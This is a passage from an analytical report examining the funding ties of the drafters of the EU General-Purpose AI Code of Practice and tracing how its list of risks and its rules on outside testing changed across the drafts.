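| Markus Anderljung | GovAI | About $6.9 million from Open Philanthropy, plus gifts from others |
| Anka Reuel | Stanford University (doctorate) | Not established |

The last nine people in the table drafted the Safety and Security chapter. "Not established" means that there may or may not have been such money. It is not established whether any of the thirteen received personal grants or fellowships.

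### GovAI and Markus Anderljung

Open Philanthropy lists ten grants to GovAI since 2020, totalling just under $13 million. Roughly three quarters of this was general support, which an organisation can spend as it thinks best. Most of the rest was for "field-building", which means training people and drawing them into AI governance.

Five of the ten grants appear to date from the drafting period. GovAI got $600,000 and $400,000 in November 2024, then about $3 million and $440,000 in February 2025, between the second and third drafts. The fifth grant, $2.5 million, was the largest of 2024. The list gives no month for it, but October is likely, because Open Philanthropy (2024) described the $400,000 grant as following support in October. Open Philanthropy was already funding GovAI before the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so the grants from the drafting period are better explained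 as renewals than as a response to Anderljung's appointment.

It is harder to tell whether Open Philanthropy paid most of his salary. GovAI spent $6.07 million in 2024 and $11.9 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The five grants equal 39% of that two-year total. Open Philanthropy had also given $3 million in May 2023, and GovAI probably spent some of it in 2024. Counting all of it raises the share to 55%. The list ends in February 2025, so a later grant could raise the share further.

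GovAI's list of other donors for 2024 included Longview Philanthropy, the Waking Up Foundation, Frank Batten IV and several anonymous donors. For 2025 it added the Survival and Flourishing Fund. GovAI also said it wanted to reduce its reliance on a "relatively small number of donors". Donors concerned with catastrophic risk together probably paid for most of GovAI's work, and therefore for most of Anderljung's salary, but the published figures don't prove it.

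GovAI also has institutional links to effective altruism. Until 2024 its fiscal sponsor, the legal body that handled its money and administration, was Effective Ventures, a charity that had also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind left GovAI's board when it became independent that year. Toby Ord, who co-founded Giving What We Can, is still on the board. Ord, Anderljung and GovAI's operations manager are the only board members of its British subsidiary. Anderljung, one of the drafters, therefore has a documented working relationship with a founder of the movement, though this doesn't establish what he believes.

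GovAI's annual reports list his role as vice-chair under its own policy work. He was its director of policy and research at the time, so GovAI presumably kept paying him while he drafted. A well-funded institute can afford to have a senior person spend part of ten months on a public document, which many campaign groups would find difficult. Funding his time may be the most concrete contribution donors made to the Code, even if none of them ever mentioned it to him.

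During the same period, GovAI advised AI companies on their safety frameworks, the documents in which a developer sets out which risks it would consider unacceptable and how it will avoid them. The final Code requires providers of the most capable models to have such a framework. Anderljung's colleagues had therefore worked on the approach that the Code adopted, which gave them an intellectual interest in it regardless of who funded GovAI.

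### LawZero and Yoshua Bengio

Bengio launched LawZero on 3 June 2025, before the Commission received the final Code. Fortune (2025) reported that LawZero had raised $30 million by then. LawZero (2025) listed the Future of Life Institute, Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation as donors during an "incubation phase" at Mila, the AI institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. LawZero did not date the gifts or give separate amounts, and some may predate his appointment in September 2024. But the incubation phase ended with the launch, so he was very probably using this money to build the project while he chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation.

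It is unclear what share of LawZero's funding came from catastrophic-risk donors. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) names Tallinn and one of the philanthropic organisations of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as backers. Schmidt's giving includes a good deal of ordinary science. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation manages funds for other donors, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and many with no interest in AI, so its name reveals little about whose money LawZero received. Fortune (2026) reported that LawZero's backers included the Gates Foundation by January 2026, after the Code was finished.

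LawZero's donors were funding a drafter's own research programme. Bengio is LawZero's president and scientific director, and the research follows his idea for Scientist AI, a system that would answer questions and could check the behaviour of AI agents without acting in the world itself. A grant to a large university, by contrast, may not fund the work of a drafter who is a professor there.

Yet Bengio depended on these donors much less than a think-tank employee would. He had a professorship and a Turing Award, and he could probably have raised research money elsewhere. In 2023 he signed the letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction, and he dates LawZero's scientific direction to that year. He had settled his public position before he had an organisation to fund, so LawZero's donors are unlikely to have given him his views.

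LawZero might benefit from stricter rules, since it proposes using Scientist AI to oversee agents, among other uses. That benefit was remote in mid-2025, because LawZero is a non-profit and its team of just over fifteen researchers was still working on the technology.

### The KIRA Center and Daniel Privitera

KIRA appears in Germany's lobby register because it tries to influence the federal government. Its entries list each donor who gave more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of the year's donations, with amounts in bands of €10,000. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024, 2025, 2026) gives the figures for 2023, 2024 and 2025 respectively.

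| Year | All gifts | GTR Foundation | Reinhard Wiesemann | Other named donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (from March) | €70,000–80,000 | €30,000–40,000 | €10,000–20,000 | None |
| 2024 | €140,000–150,000 | €30,000–40,000 | €50,000–60,000 | Joel Richard, €40,000–50,000 |
| 2025 | €170,000–180,000 | €110,000–120,000 | €30,000–40,000 | Mercator Stiftung, €10,000–20,000 |

Open Philanthropy is not among the named donors, and the reported bands make a large unnamed gift from it unlikely. In 2024, unnamed gifts totalled at most €30,000, and no single one can have been much above €15,000. KIRA also had some business income in 2023 and 2024, which the entries don't itemise. It reported no public grant of more than €10,000 in any of the three years.

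The main uncertainty is who finances the GTR Foundation. It supplied at most 29% of KIRA's gifts in 2024 and about two thirds in 2025, although the drafting took up only the first half of that year. If a catastrophic-risk donor finances the foundation, Privitera belongs in the count for 2025. Otherwise, the register shows no sign of such money. The register entries give only the foundation's name, so neither including nor excluding Privitera would be justified.

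According to the register, KIRA lobbied from 2023 for the AI Act to include binding transparency and evaluation duties on general-purpose AI. It argued that these duties should fall on the companies that provide the models, not just on those that use them. After the negotiators agreed on a text with such duties in December 2023, KIRA urged the German government to vote for it. Privitera was one of its two registered lobbyists. In March 2025, six days after the third draft came out, KIRA sent four parts of the German government a proposal for an AI Security Institute that would detect AI-aided threats to national security.

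Privitera had campaigned for the AI Act before he helped draft the Code that spells out its requirements. Many other participants in the Code process, including AI companies and rights groups, had also lobbied on the Act, but most could only comment on the drafts. His campaigning is better evidence of possible bias than the donors' names, because it shows what he thought the law should do before the AI Office appointed him.

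### The same test for company money

If a grant from Open Philanthropy counts as a tie, so should money from Google or Microsoft, both of which signed the Code. Neither GovAI nor KIRA names an AI company among its donors, but some doubt remains because GovAI has anonymous donors and KIRA has unitemised income. LawZero received money from one of Schmidt's philanthropies, and his fortune comes largely from Google. Stanford and Mila have worked with the technology industry for years, but it is not established how much company money reached the drafters there during the drafting. Three drafters were at Stanford and Bengio was at Mila, so the amount could considerably change the overall picture of the drafters' funding.

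The clearest tie between a drafter and a company is Nitarshan Rajkumar's job at Anthropic, which signed the Code. He was working on international policy at the company by November 2025, four months after the Code came out, according to GovAI's list of speakers at a London event. The list doesn't say when he joined, and nothing indicates that he was discussing a job while he drafted. Still, a company salary is a more direct tie than a foundation's grant to a think tank, so a critic who objects to the grants would have to consider it too.

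Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) described several of the donors' links with AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In 2021, Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, joined a $124 million investment round in Anthropic led by Tallinn. Luke Muehlhauser, a senior Open Philanthropy official, sat on Anthropic's board at the time of the article. Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from Anthropic back into his philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, called the idea that the organisation acted for financial gain "misguided".

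Even if one doubts Levine, it isn't obvious which rules would serve such an interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued in 2023 that licensing would entrench the leading companies because only some companies could comply. Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies and leave smaller ones alone. The Code's Safety and Security chapter fits Levine's description because it applies only to the most capable models. But a newcomer building such a model would face the same costs with less money, so Raji's worry about licensing would apply to the Code too. Without knowing which effect is larger, nobody can infer from an investment in Anthropic what kind of Code the investor would have wanted.

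### How the count changes with the definition

The number of drafters with a tie ranges from none to nearly half, depending on what counts.

| What counts as a tie | Of all thirteen | Of the nine on safety and security |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk donors pay most of the salary | None proved, one likely | None proved, one likely |
| Such a donor supported the employer or the drafter's own project during the drafting | At least two | At least two |
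| Such a donor supported the employer at any time, even after the Code | At least five | At least four |
| The drafter has published with GovAI researchers | At least six | At least five |

Anderljung is the only drafter who likely meets the strictest definition. Bengio is a university professor, so his salary presumably comes from the university, though his arrangements with LawZero are not public. The next definition covers both of them, and would also cover Privitera if a catastrophic-risk donor funds the GTR Foundation. No current or past grant has been established for the other ten, so the documented minimum remains two even if past grants are counted.

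The count rises to five because of a single small grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for 2026 includes at least $35,000 from Tallinn for a Stanford project on checking the safety of AI with Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Bommasani, Schaake and Reuel all worked or studied at Stanford during the drafting, so on a literal reading all three now have an employer with a tie. The grant came after the Code, and there is no sign that any of them was involved in it. A fuller search of grants to large universities might well raise the count towards thirteen, but the higher count would mean very little.

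The last definition counts professional ties rather than money. Rajkumar and Anderljung published a paper on infrastructure for AI agents with six others in January 2025, when both were vice-chairs. GovAI's reports also include work by Reuel on technical AI governance and by Bommasani on how companies should report tests for chemical and biological dangers. Bengio chaired the international report on AI safety, Privitera was its lead writer, and two GovAI researchers helped write the 2025 edition. These six people clearly belong to one professional community. But Bommasani worked on the transparency chapter, to which a charge about catastrophic risk hardly applies. An even broader definition could include Ziosi, whose institute in Oxford also employs Ord.

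Two of the nine drafters had donors' support for their current work while they were writing the chapter in question, which is the most useful figure for assessing the accusation as critics usually put it. Both had senior roles, Bengio as one of the three chairs and Anderljung as a vice-chair for internal risk management. But two is well short of the majority that talk of capture suggests. At least three of the other seven would also need to have similar ties to reach a majority.

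### The Horizon fellows in Washington

The best-known case of funders concerned with catastrophic risk paying for government staff is in the United States. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy paid the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which it had "effectively created" in 2022. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Three senators who led work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow, as did Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI. Other fellows worked at the Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay for such placements.

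Ethics specialists objected mainly to donors paying the salaries of people doing public work. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and argued that fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that the programme had no policy goals and that nobody screened applicants for their beliefs about AI. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, added that Horizon did not steer fellows to particular offices. Some of the offices also played down the fellows' role. Young's fellow dealt mainly with biosecurity, and a former fellow on the Senate Commerce Committee had worked largely on a semiconductor law.

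Anderljung's position is the nearest parallel in the Code process to a Horizon fellow's, because GovAI probably paid him, largely with donors' money, while he worked on a public text. But the two cases differ considerably. Horizon existed to place people in government, whereas GovAI had employed Anderljung as a researcher for years before the Code. The AI Office chose its drafters after an open call, according to the Commission's announcement in IEU Monitoring. A fellow in a senator's office works out of public view, but the AI Office published the names and posts of its thirteen drafters, and their drafts went to hundreds of participants.

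The comparison is less favorable to the Commission on disclosure. Skaggs complained that outsiders couldn't easily see who funded a fellow. The drafters' official biographies gave their jobs but not their employers' donors, so a participant who wanted to know who funded GovAI had to look it up. GovAI made this fairly easy by naming its main donors in its annual reports, and German law required KIRA to publish its larger donors. LawZero's donors became public only when it launched, a few weeks before the drafting ended.

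GovAI lists the EU AI Office among the places where its 2024 fellows and visiting scholars went on to work, and it has lent staff to the British government and the OECD. Luca Bertuzzi's comment was about officials' links, so the people who joined the AI Office fit it better than any of the drafters do, and they give it some factual support. But GovAI doesn't say how many there were or whether they worked on safety. They had also left GovAI for their new jobs, whereas Horizon's fellows were still paid with Open Philanthropy's money while they worked in Congress.

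### Donors choose people who already agree with them

Suppose that 100 experts could advise on AI rules and that 40 of them put catastrophic risks first. A donor who shares that view funds 30 of the 40 and 5 of the other 60. Catastrophic risks then come first for 30 of the 35 people with grants (86%), but for only 10 of the 65 without (15%). The grants haven't changed anyone's mind in this invented example, but the percentages make it look as if they have.

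The Horizon programme's stated criteria included selection of this kind. Open Philanthropy wrote in August 2022 that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also wrote that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not require any particular worldview, and Horizon later removed the wording about shared interests from its website. A donor has good reason to select this way, because a researcher who already cares about a problem is likely to work harder on it.

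To separate selection from influence, we would need to know what people thought before they were funded, or compare successful applicants with those who narrowly missed out. There is very little such evidence for the drafters. Bengio's 2023 statements predate LawZero, which suggests selection. KIRA had money from the GTR Foundation in its first year of business, so there is no earlier period to compare. Open Philanthropy was supporting GovAI by 2020, and we would need an account of Anderljung's views before and after he joined to say more about him.

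The timing of a grant is poor evidence that the donor instructed the recipient. In another case from Politico's investigation, Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on risks from advanced AI. The same month, the RAND researcher Jeff Alstott sent allies a detailed plan for licensing AI, which he said about 40 congressional staffers had already seen. RAND denied that the money had affected its recommendations. The sequence of events would have been the same if the donor wanted licensing and the researcher had long favoured it himself. Proving that a donor gave instructions would require other evidence, such as a condition in a grant agreement or a message from the donor about the text. No evidence of either kind has come to light for the Code.

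A grant is also not reliable evidence of what its recipient believes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of grants for 2026 includes $142,000 from Tallinn for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which works on civic freedoms and has argued for stronger protection of fundamental rights in AI rules. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $55 million ahead of the center's launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. The center's spokesperson told Politico that it has full discretion over its research and that some of its researchers emphasise harms that AI already causes.

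But donors can still affect selection by changing who is available, without persuading or instructing anyone. In the invented example, the 30 funded experts can work on AI rules full time, publish more and answer public calls, while many of the others teach or have day jobs. An official who looks for experienced candidates will then find mostly people who put catastrophic risks first, although they are a minority of the 100.

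GovAI hosted 36 fellows in 2024 and 81 in 2025, and applications for its fellowships rose from 670 in 2023 to 18,000 in 2025. About 60% of its former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Raji, who wanted Congress to deal with present harms, complained in 2023 that her side was far less organised and had far less money. If the same was true in Europe, the AI Office would have had fewer experienced candidates to choose from on that side of the field than on the other.

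Both supporters and critics of the Washington network told Politico that it had grown because government lacked technical staff. Zwetsloot said he hoped such fellowships would one day be unnecessary, and that offices needed experts partly to keep corporate lobbyists from overpowering them. The AI Office was less than a year old when it announced the drafters, and it probably had a similar shortage. Without the donors, it might have found more people who study discrimination, or it might have had to rely more on people from the companies.

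## What the successive drafts show

Funding records show who paid some of the drafters, but the text is better evidence of whether the Code leans towards catastrophic risks. The drafters published three drafts and a final version in just under eight months. In the second and third drafts, they explained many of their changes in notes beside the rules. The list of risks that a provider must always assess and the rules on testing by outsiders are the parts most relevant to the accusation.

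### The list of risks

Every version has a short list of risks that a provider must assess for each of its most capable models. The provider judges whether any other risk is systemic, under instructions that changed from draft to draft. The list matters because a provider cannot avoid assessing a listed risk by arguing that it isn't systemic. It mattered more in the third draft, which required providers to define measurable levels of each listed risk, including one they would treat as unacceptable. Such levels were optional for other risks.

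In the table, "always" means the risk is on the list. "Must consider" means the provider has to examine the risk but may conclude that it is not systemic. "If appropriate" gives the provider more discretion over whether to examine the risk, and "may consider" leaves that choice entirely to the provider.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
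|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Always | Always | Always | Always |
| Cyber attack | Always | Always | Always | Always |
| Loss of control | Always | Always | Always | Always |
| Manipulation | Always | Always | Always | Always |
| Discrimination | Always, if large-scale and illegal | Always, if large-scale and illegal | If appropriate | Must consider |
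| Other fundamental rights, such as privacy | May consider | Must consider | If appropriate | Must consider |
| Democracy | Always as part of manipulation; otherwise may consider | Always as part of manipulation; otherwise must consider | If appropriate | Always as part of manipulation; otherwise must consider |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists six risks: the four in the top rows, discrimination, and the use of AI to automate AI research, which could speed up development unpredictably. The drafters did not regard the list as settled, since they asked readers which criteria should make a risk systemic and how to deal with AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

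The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) cut the list to five by moving automated AI research under "loss of human oversight", a new name for loss of control. It kept discrimination on the list and described it more fully, with the example of a model that passes illegal discriminatory patterns on to the many products built on it. Providers also had to consider a second group of risks, including surveillance and sexual images made without consent.

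The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* removed discrimination from the list of risks, leaving four. It also removed references to elections and democratic values from the entry on manipulation, although that entry still covered the manipulation of powerful decision-makers and the exploitation of people because of protected characteristics. Discrimination, privacy and democracy moved to an appendix of "other types of risks for potential consideration".

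Critics slightly overstated the change when they said that these risks had become voluntary. Providers still had to assess any other systemic risk that they could reasonably foresee and that was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But they had to consult the appendix only "as appropriate", and a company that wanted to ignore discrimination could have quoted the drafters' note, which mentioned additional risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

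The final version, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), keeps the four risks and adds a compulsory procedure for finding others. The provider starts from the types of harm in the Act's definition of systemic risk, including harm to fundamental rights. It then lists specific risks, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, democratic processes, child abuse images and the concentration of power. Finally, it decides which of these risks meet the Act's definition, which requires, among other things, that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities.

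Suppose a provider finds that its new model ranks job applicants with foreign-sounding names lower. Under the second draft, it would have had to assess large-scale discrimination in full. Under the final text, it must put discrimination on its initial list of risks, but it can then observe that much weaker models show the same bias, conclude that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models, and stop assessing it. The third draft contained the same condition. A provider cannot set aside cyber attacks in this way. ALLAI was right that the drafters had dropped the division into "selected" and "other" risks, but the practical gain for discrimination may be small.

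### The drafters' reasons

In their note on the third draft, the drafters wrote that they had focused the list on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They wrote that some of the removed risks were serious, but thought other rules would deal with them better. They named EU laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets, as well as the parts of the AI Act on AI systems.

The last of these depends on the distinction between a model and a system. A model is general-purpose, and a system is a product built with it, such as software for sorting job applications. The drafters thought discrimination shows up mostly in the system, where the AI Act already places duties on the company that makes the hiring software.

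That argument has some force. Data protection law and the AI Act's rules on hiring software make companies check their own products, whereas laws against biological weapons mostly punish people who make or use the weapons. Without the Code, fewer rules would require an AI company to find out whether its model helps such people. But the maker of the hiring software may be a small firm that cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. If the bias comes from the model, that firm is responsible for a problem that the model's provider is equipped to fix.

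The drafters also gave a more practical reason in an explainer published with the third draft. According to the civil-society letter sent to the Commission that March, they wanted to "make the AI Act compliance as easy as possible" by using a type of safety framework that many companies already had. The drafters were unusually direct here in acknowledging that existing company practice shaped the text. But a drafter who cared only about catastrophic risks could have given the same reason, because those frameworks focus on such risks.

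The Commission may also have influenced the change. In a box in the second draft, the AI Office wrote that "systemic risk" must mean the same thing for every provider, including those that do not sign the Code, so it thought some of the list might belong in its own guidelines. The AI Office also gave the drafters legal advice. It could have told them between December and March to stay closer to the Act's definition, but no published document shows that it did.

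### The letters of March 2025

A week after the third draft appeared, CDT Europe, a digital rights organisation, objected on legal grounds in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights, and that Recital 110 of its explanatory preamble names harmful bias, discrimination and damage to privacy. None of these was on the new list. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had taken part in three of the working groups, told the AI Office that the draft moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act".

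On 25 March, people who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission's Henna Virkkunen. They included the lead MEPs from several political groups and representatives of the Spanish presidency, which had negotiated for the member states in late 2023. Sixteen organisations and individuals then sent her their own letter, which CDT published. It summarises the negotiators' argument.

The dispute is about the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm, for instance to fundamental rights. The drafters gave most weight to the word "specific", while the negotiators gave more to the impact requirement. The negotiators argued that reach or foreseeable harm already makes a risk significant, so the Code should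 not narrow the definition further by severity.

Neither reading is absurd. The mention of fundamental rights still has a purpose on the drafters' reading, because a new capability might harm rights in a way that older models could not. It is harder to see what the word "specific" excludes if the negotiators' reading is right. The negotiators' recollection of what they meant is useful, but a court would give more weight to the text they adopted.

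The civil-society letter also relied on Article 51, which lets the Commission classify a model as having systemic risk if its impact is equivalent to that of a highly capable one. This argument is weaker because Article 51 determines which models fall under the rules, not which of their risks providers must assess.

Recital 110 is a bigger problem for the drafters. It lists the dangers that international approaches have identified, including loss of control, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves. It also lists harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation and threats to privacy. A recital guides how a law is interpreted but cannot override its articles, so the drafters were free to decide that discrimination failed the test in Article 3(65). But they could not use the recital to justify keeping loss of control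 without explaining why it did not also justify keeping discrimination.

The letter's signatories objected on practical grounds that if a provider left a risk out, outside evaluators would not test for it and companies building on the model might receive no information about it. In reply to the point about existing frameworks, they said that only one of the company frameworks the drafters had cited made a serious attempt to cover human rights and child abuse material, and that Meta's and Google's omitted bias and discrimination.

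The signatories also cited the international report on AI safety led by Bengio and Privitera, two of the nine drafters. Its January 2025 edition, published only weeks before the third draft, described biased outputs, privacy violations and AI-generated child abuse images as well-established harms. Bengio and Privitera may have thought these harms did not belong in a code on systemic risk, but they evidently thought the harms were real.

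Rights groups such as ARTICLE 19 signed alongside The Future Society and Pour Demain, two policy organisations that also work on dangers from the most advanced models, so the signatories do not divide neatly into a rights camp and a catastrophic-risk camp either. They feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up".

### How far outsiders must test a model

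The Decoder noticed in November 2024 that the first draft went further than the AI Act on outside testing of models. As Ebers pointed out, Article 55 does not require outside testing, and Recital 114 treats it as an alternative to internal testing. Outside specialists may find dangers that a company misses when it tests its own models, and the company has an interest in good results.

| Version | When outsiders must test before release | What happens if the provider finds no qualified tester |
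|---|---|---|
| First draft | "Sufficient" testing, where appropriate | No rule |
| Second draft | Only if the provider cannot show that the model adds no risk, or lacks the expertise to test it | It relies on its own tests and explains why |
| Third draft | For every systemic risk identified, unless the model is similar to, or derived from, one already accepted as safe | It counts the missing tests as extra uncertainty |
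| Final text | As in the third draft, with a looser test of similarity | It counts the missing tests as extra uncertainty |

The first draft was broad but vague. It required independent testing before release, for example by the AI Office, but the drafters asked readers when such testing would be unnecessary or counterproductive.

Providers replied that there were too few competent evaluators, that the work would be burdensome and that the requirement could in effect become a system of pre-approval. Other participants wanted compulsory testing. In the second draft, the drafters limited the requirement to models that might add risk beyond those already on sale, and to risks that the provider lacked the expertise to assess. They also made clear that a provider could reject an evaluator's recommendations.

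The third draft made outside testing the normal rule. A provider could avoid it by showing that its model was at least as safe as one already on the market, but the drafters now specified that such a model could not create new risk scenarios, score higher on relevant tests or have additional capabilities. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of AI on society, thought the safeguards as a whole had been "considerably diluted" since November, but welcomed this change because it made it harder for companies to exempt themselves. A clearly more capable model would probably have needed outside testing under the December draft too.

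Companies did win concessions in March. The rule would not start until November 2025, which gave them time to find evaluators. They could reject evaluators who would not protect trade secrets, and they did not have to use the AI Office.

The final text, published in July, relaxed the comparison between models. Providers may disregard small gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk, and they can use models that went on sale before 10 July for comparison, instead of before 2 May as in the third draft. The final text is stricter in other respects. It removes the grace period until November, and its example of an adequate search for evaluators is a public call lasting 20 business days, up from two weeks.

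The rules on testing after release changed in a similar way. Few people objected to them in the first round. The second draft added protection for researchers who test models in good faith and "non-restrictive" access, a wording that caused concern. Under the third draft, ordinary access through a programming interface was enough, but companies also had to give suitable researchers free credits and access to versions without some of the usual safeguards.

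### What four explanations predict

Critics who see a tilt towards catastrophic risks usually attribute it to the drafters' beliefs. It could also reflect pressure from companies, the wording of the Act, or the state of evaluation science together with the safety frameworks companies already had. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | The list of risks | Outside testing |
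|---|---|---|
| The drafters' convictions | Catastrophic risks stay, and rights risks rank lower from the start | Strict, with the drafters resisting attempts to weaken it |
| Company pressure | The list gets shorter, losing first the risks that are hard to fix in the model | Weaker in each draft |
| The Act's wording | The list follows Article 3(65) and Recital 110 | Optional |
| Evaluation science and existing frameworks | Risks that companies already test for stay | Required only where competent evaluators exist |

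Weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control stayed on the list in every draft, but this is almost worthless as evidence of the drafters' convictions. Drafters with no interest in effective altruism would probably have included them too. Recital 110 names all three, companies' frameworks covered many of the same risks, and Google did not ask the drafters to remove any of the three in its lobbying papers.

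The inclusion of manipulation is slightly more informative, because company practice explains it less well. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risk categories tracked in its framework in April 2025, but the drafters kept manipulation on their list in July. The Act's references to disinformation and democracy explain that decision better. Manipulation is also the listed risk closest to the concerns of rights groups.

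The first draft counts against the claim that the drafters set out to exclude rights. They wrote it in about six weeks, before companies and campaigners had commented on any text, so it is probably the best public indication of what they would have written without outside pressure. They put large-scale discrimination on the same list as biological weapons. They may have done so only because Recital 110 mentioned it, or to avoid an early quarrel, but they were still willing to include it.

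The removal of discrimination from the list of risks in March is consistent with too many explanations to support any one of them. Drafters who considered catastrophic risks more important might have removed it once they had to shorten the list. Google had asked on 17 February, about three weeks before the third draft, for a list limited to risks that a provider can mitigate in the model itself. The narrow reading of Article 3(65) would also lead to the removal, as would copying the companies' frameworks. The Act's wording did not change between December and March, so it cannot be the whole explanation. The drafters must have come to read it more strictly, either on their own or because someone persuaded them.

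Existing frameworks, which the drafters themselves pointed to, explain the removal much better than evaluation science alone. Researchers had been measuring bias for years before anyone had a settled test for loss of control, and the civil-society letter cited an engineering consortium, MLCommons, that had already published a list of hazards for testing general-purpose models. If the drafters had chosen risks by how well people could measure them, discrimination would have had a stronger case for inclusion than loss of control.

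None of the four explanations predicts the partial return of rights to the list in July. The change followed public complaints from the Act's negotiators and civil society and went in the direction they had asked for, so political pressure is the most likely cause. Either the drafters did not have the final say over the list, or they changed their minds.

The changes to the outside testing duty help more in distinguishing between the explanations. After companies objected to the duty in the first draft, the drafters weakened it in December but strengthened it in March, in the same draft that removed discrimination. If company pressure had decided the matter, the duty should have kept getting weaker. The Act's wording does not explain the March change, since it leaves outside testing optional. The shortage of evaluators explains the grace period and the exceptions, but not why the drafters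 strengthened the rule. This is the clearest sign in the texts that the drafters had views of their own and were prepared to defend them against companies.

People outside effective altruism held those views too. The Ada Lovelace Institute called independent assessment "a critical mechanism", and the civil-society letter complained that the third draft would limit the benefits of such assessment by leaving out risks to rights. Drafters from a rights background might well have written a similar rule. The rule therefore shows that the drafters' convictions mattered, but not that those convictions came from effective altruism.

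The Future of Life Institute, one of LawZero's donors, was still lobbying for mandatory independent review in June 2025, a month before the final text. If organisations of this kind had controlled the drafting, the institute would have had less reason to lobby from outside so late. The July text kept the review requirement but fell short of a strict mandate, because it also kept exceptions and made one of them easier to use. This is only modest evidence against capture, since an organisation may also lobby to protect what it has already won.

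Samwald's working group dealt with identifying risks, and neither he nor his vice-chairs have been shown to have received money from catastrophic-risk donors. Bengio and Anderljung, the two drafters with documented funding from such donors, worked in other groups. Anderljung's group was responsible for governance, including outside assessment. The documented funding is therefore linked more closely to the provision that rights groups welcomed than to the one they attacked. But the groups worked closely together, and all nine drafters put their names to the final chapter, so the text alone doesn't show who wrote a given sentence.

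### Smaller traces in the wording

The strongest textual evidence for a catastrophic-risk outlook is the four characteristics with which the drafters supplemented the legal definition in the second draft: harm that happens fast, sets off chain reactions, cannot be reversed, or can be caused by just a few people. These describe an engineered pandemic or an attack on a power grid much better than they describe discrimination, which usually builds up through thousands of ordinary decisions. The drafters still listed discrimination in that draft, so the characteristics alone did not exclude it. In July they made these characteristics secondary to the legal test and added another, that a risk grows with the model's reach, which fits discrimination well.

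The drafters also used less of the AI safety field's language after November. One of the first draft's guiding principles was the "support and growth of the AI safety ecosystem". In December they changed this to an ecosystem for "safe, human centric and trustworthy AI", which is closer to the Act's language. They also shortened "dangerous model capabilities" to "model capabilities". The drafters seem to have started with their profession's vocabulary and adjusted it after others commented.

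The phrase "non-human welfare" suggests effective altruism more specifically. The drafters added it in the second draft to the risks that a provider had to consider, and it is still among the examples in the final text. The term is unusual in AI regulation, and farm-animal welfare is one of the movement's main causes. But the EU treaties recognise animals as sentient beings, and any of the hundreds of participants could have proposed the addition. A provider can also consider the subject and set it aside, so the phrase places very little burden on companies.

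### The problem of motive

Comparing the drafts shows what changed and when, but not why. The drafters might have removed discrimination from the text because they thought it less important, because they feared that companies would refuse to sign, or because a Commission lawyer told them it failed the legal test. Different drafters may have agreed to the deletion for different reasons. Their stated reasons help somewhat, but people who write a public document have good reason to give only the legal argument. Internal comments, unpublished versions and the AI Office's legal advice would be much better evidence.

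The closest thing to such evidence is a statement that the nine drafters of the Safety and Security chapter issued with the final text. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) reproduces it. The drafters mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but did not say what these were. They also wrote that the core of the legal definition is that a risk must be specific to capabilities at or beyond those of the most advanced models. They asked the Commission to state publicly that it would interpret the duties as applying only to such risks.

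The drafters were therefore still defending the narrow reading after the negotiators had attacked it and the final text had partly accommodated their objections. This defence is hard to explain as a mere concession to companies, although the companies had yet to sign. The narrow reading would also help providers set discrimination aside, as in the example of the job applicants.

Their stated concern, however, was the number of companies affected. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and expected the Act's computing threshold to cover hundreds of models within a few years. Someone who mainly wanted to spare smaller companies an expensive procedure would have asked for the same thing. The statement is good evidence that the nine themselves held the narrow reading by July 2025, but much weaker evidence of what they believed the previous November, when they put discrimination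 on the list.

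## Who had the power to shape the text

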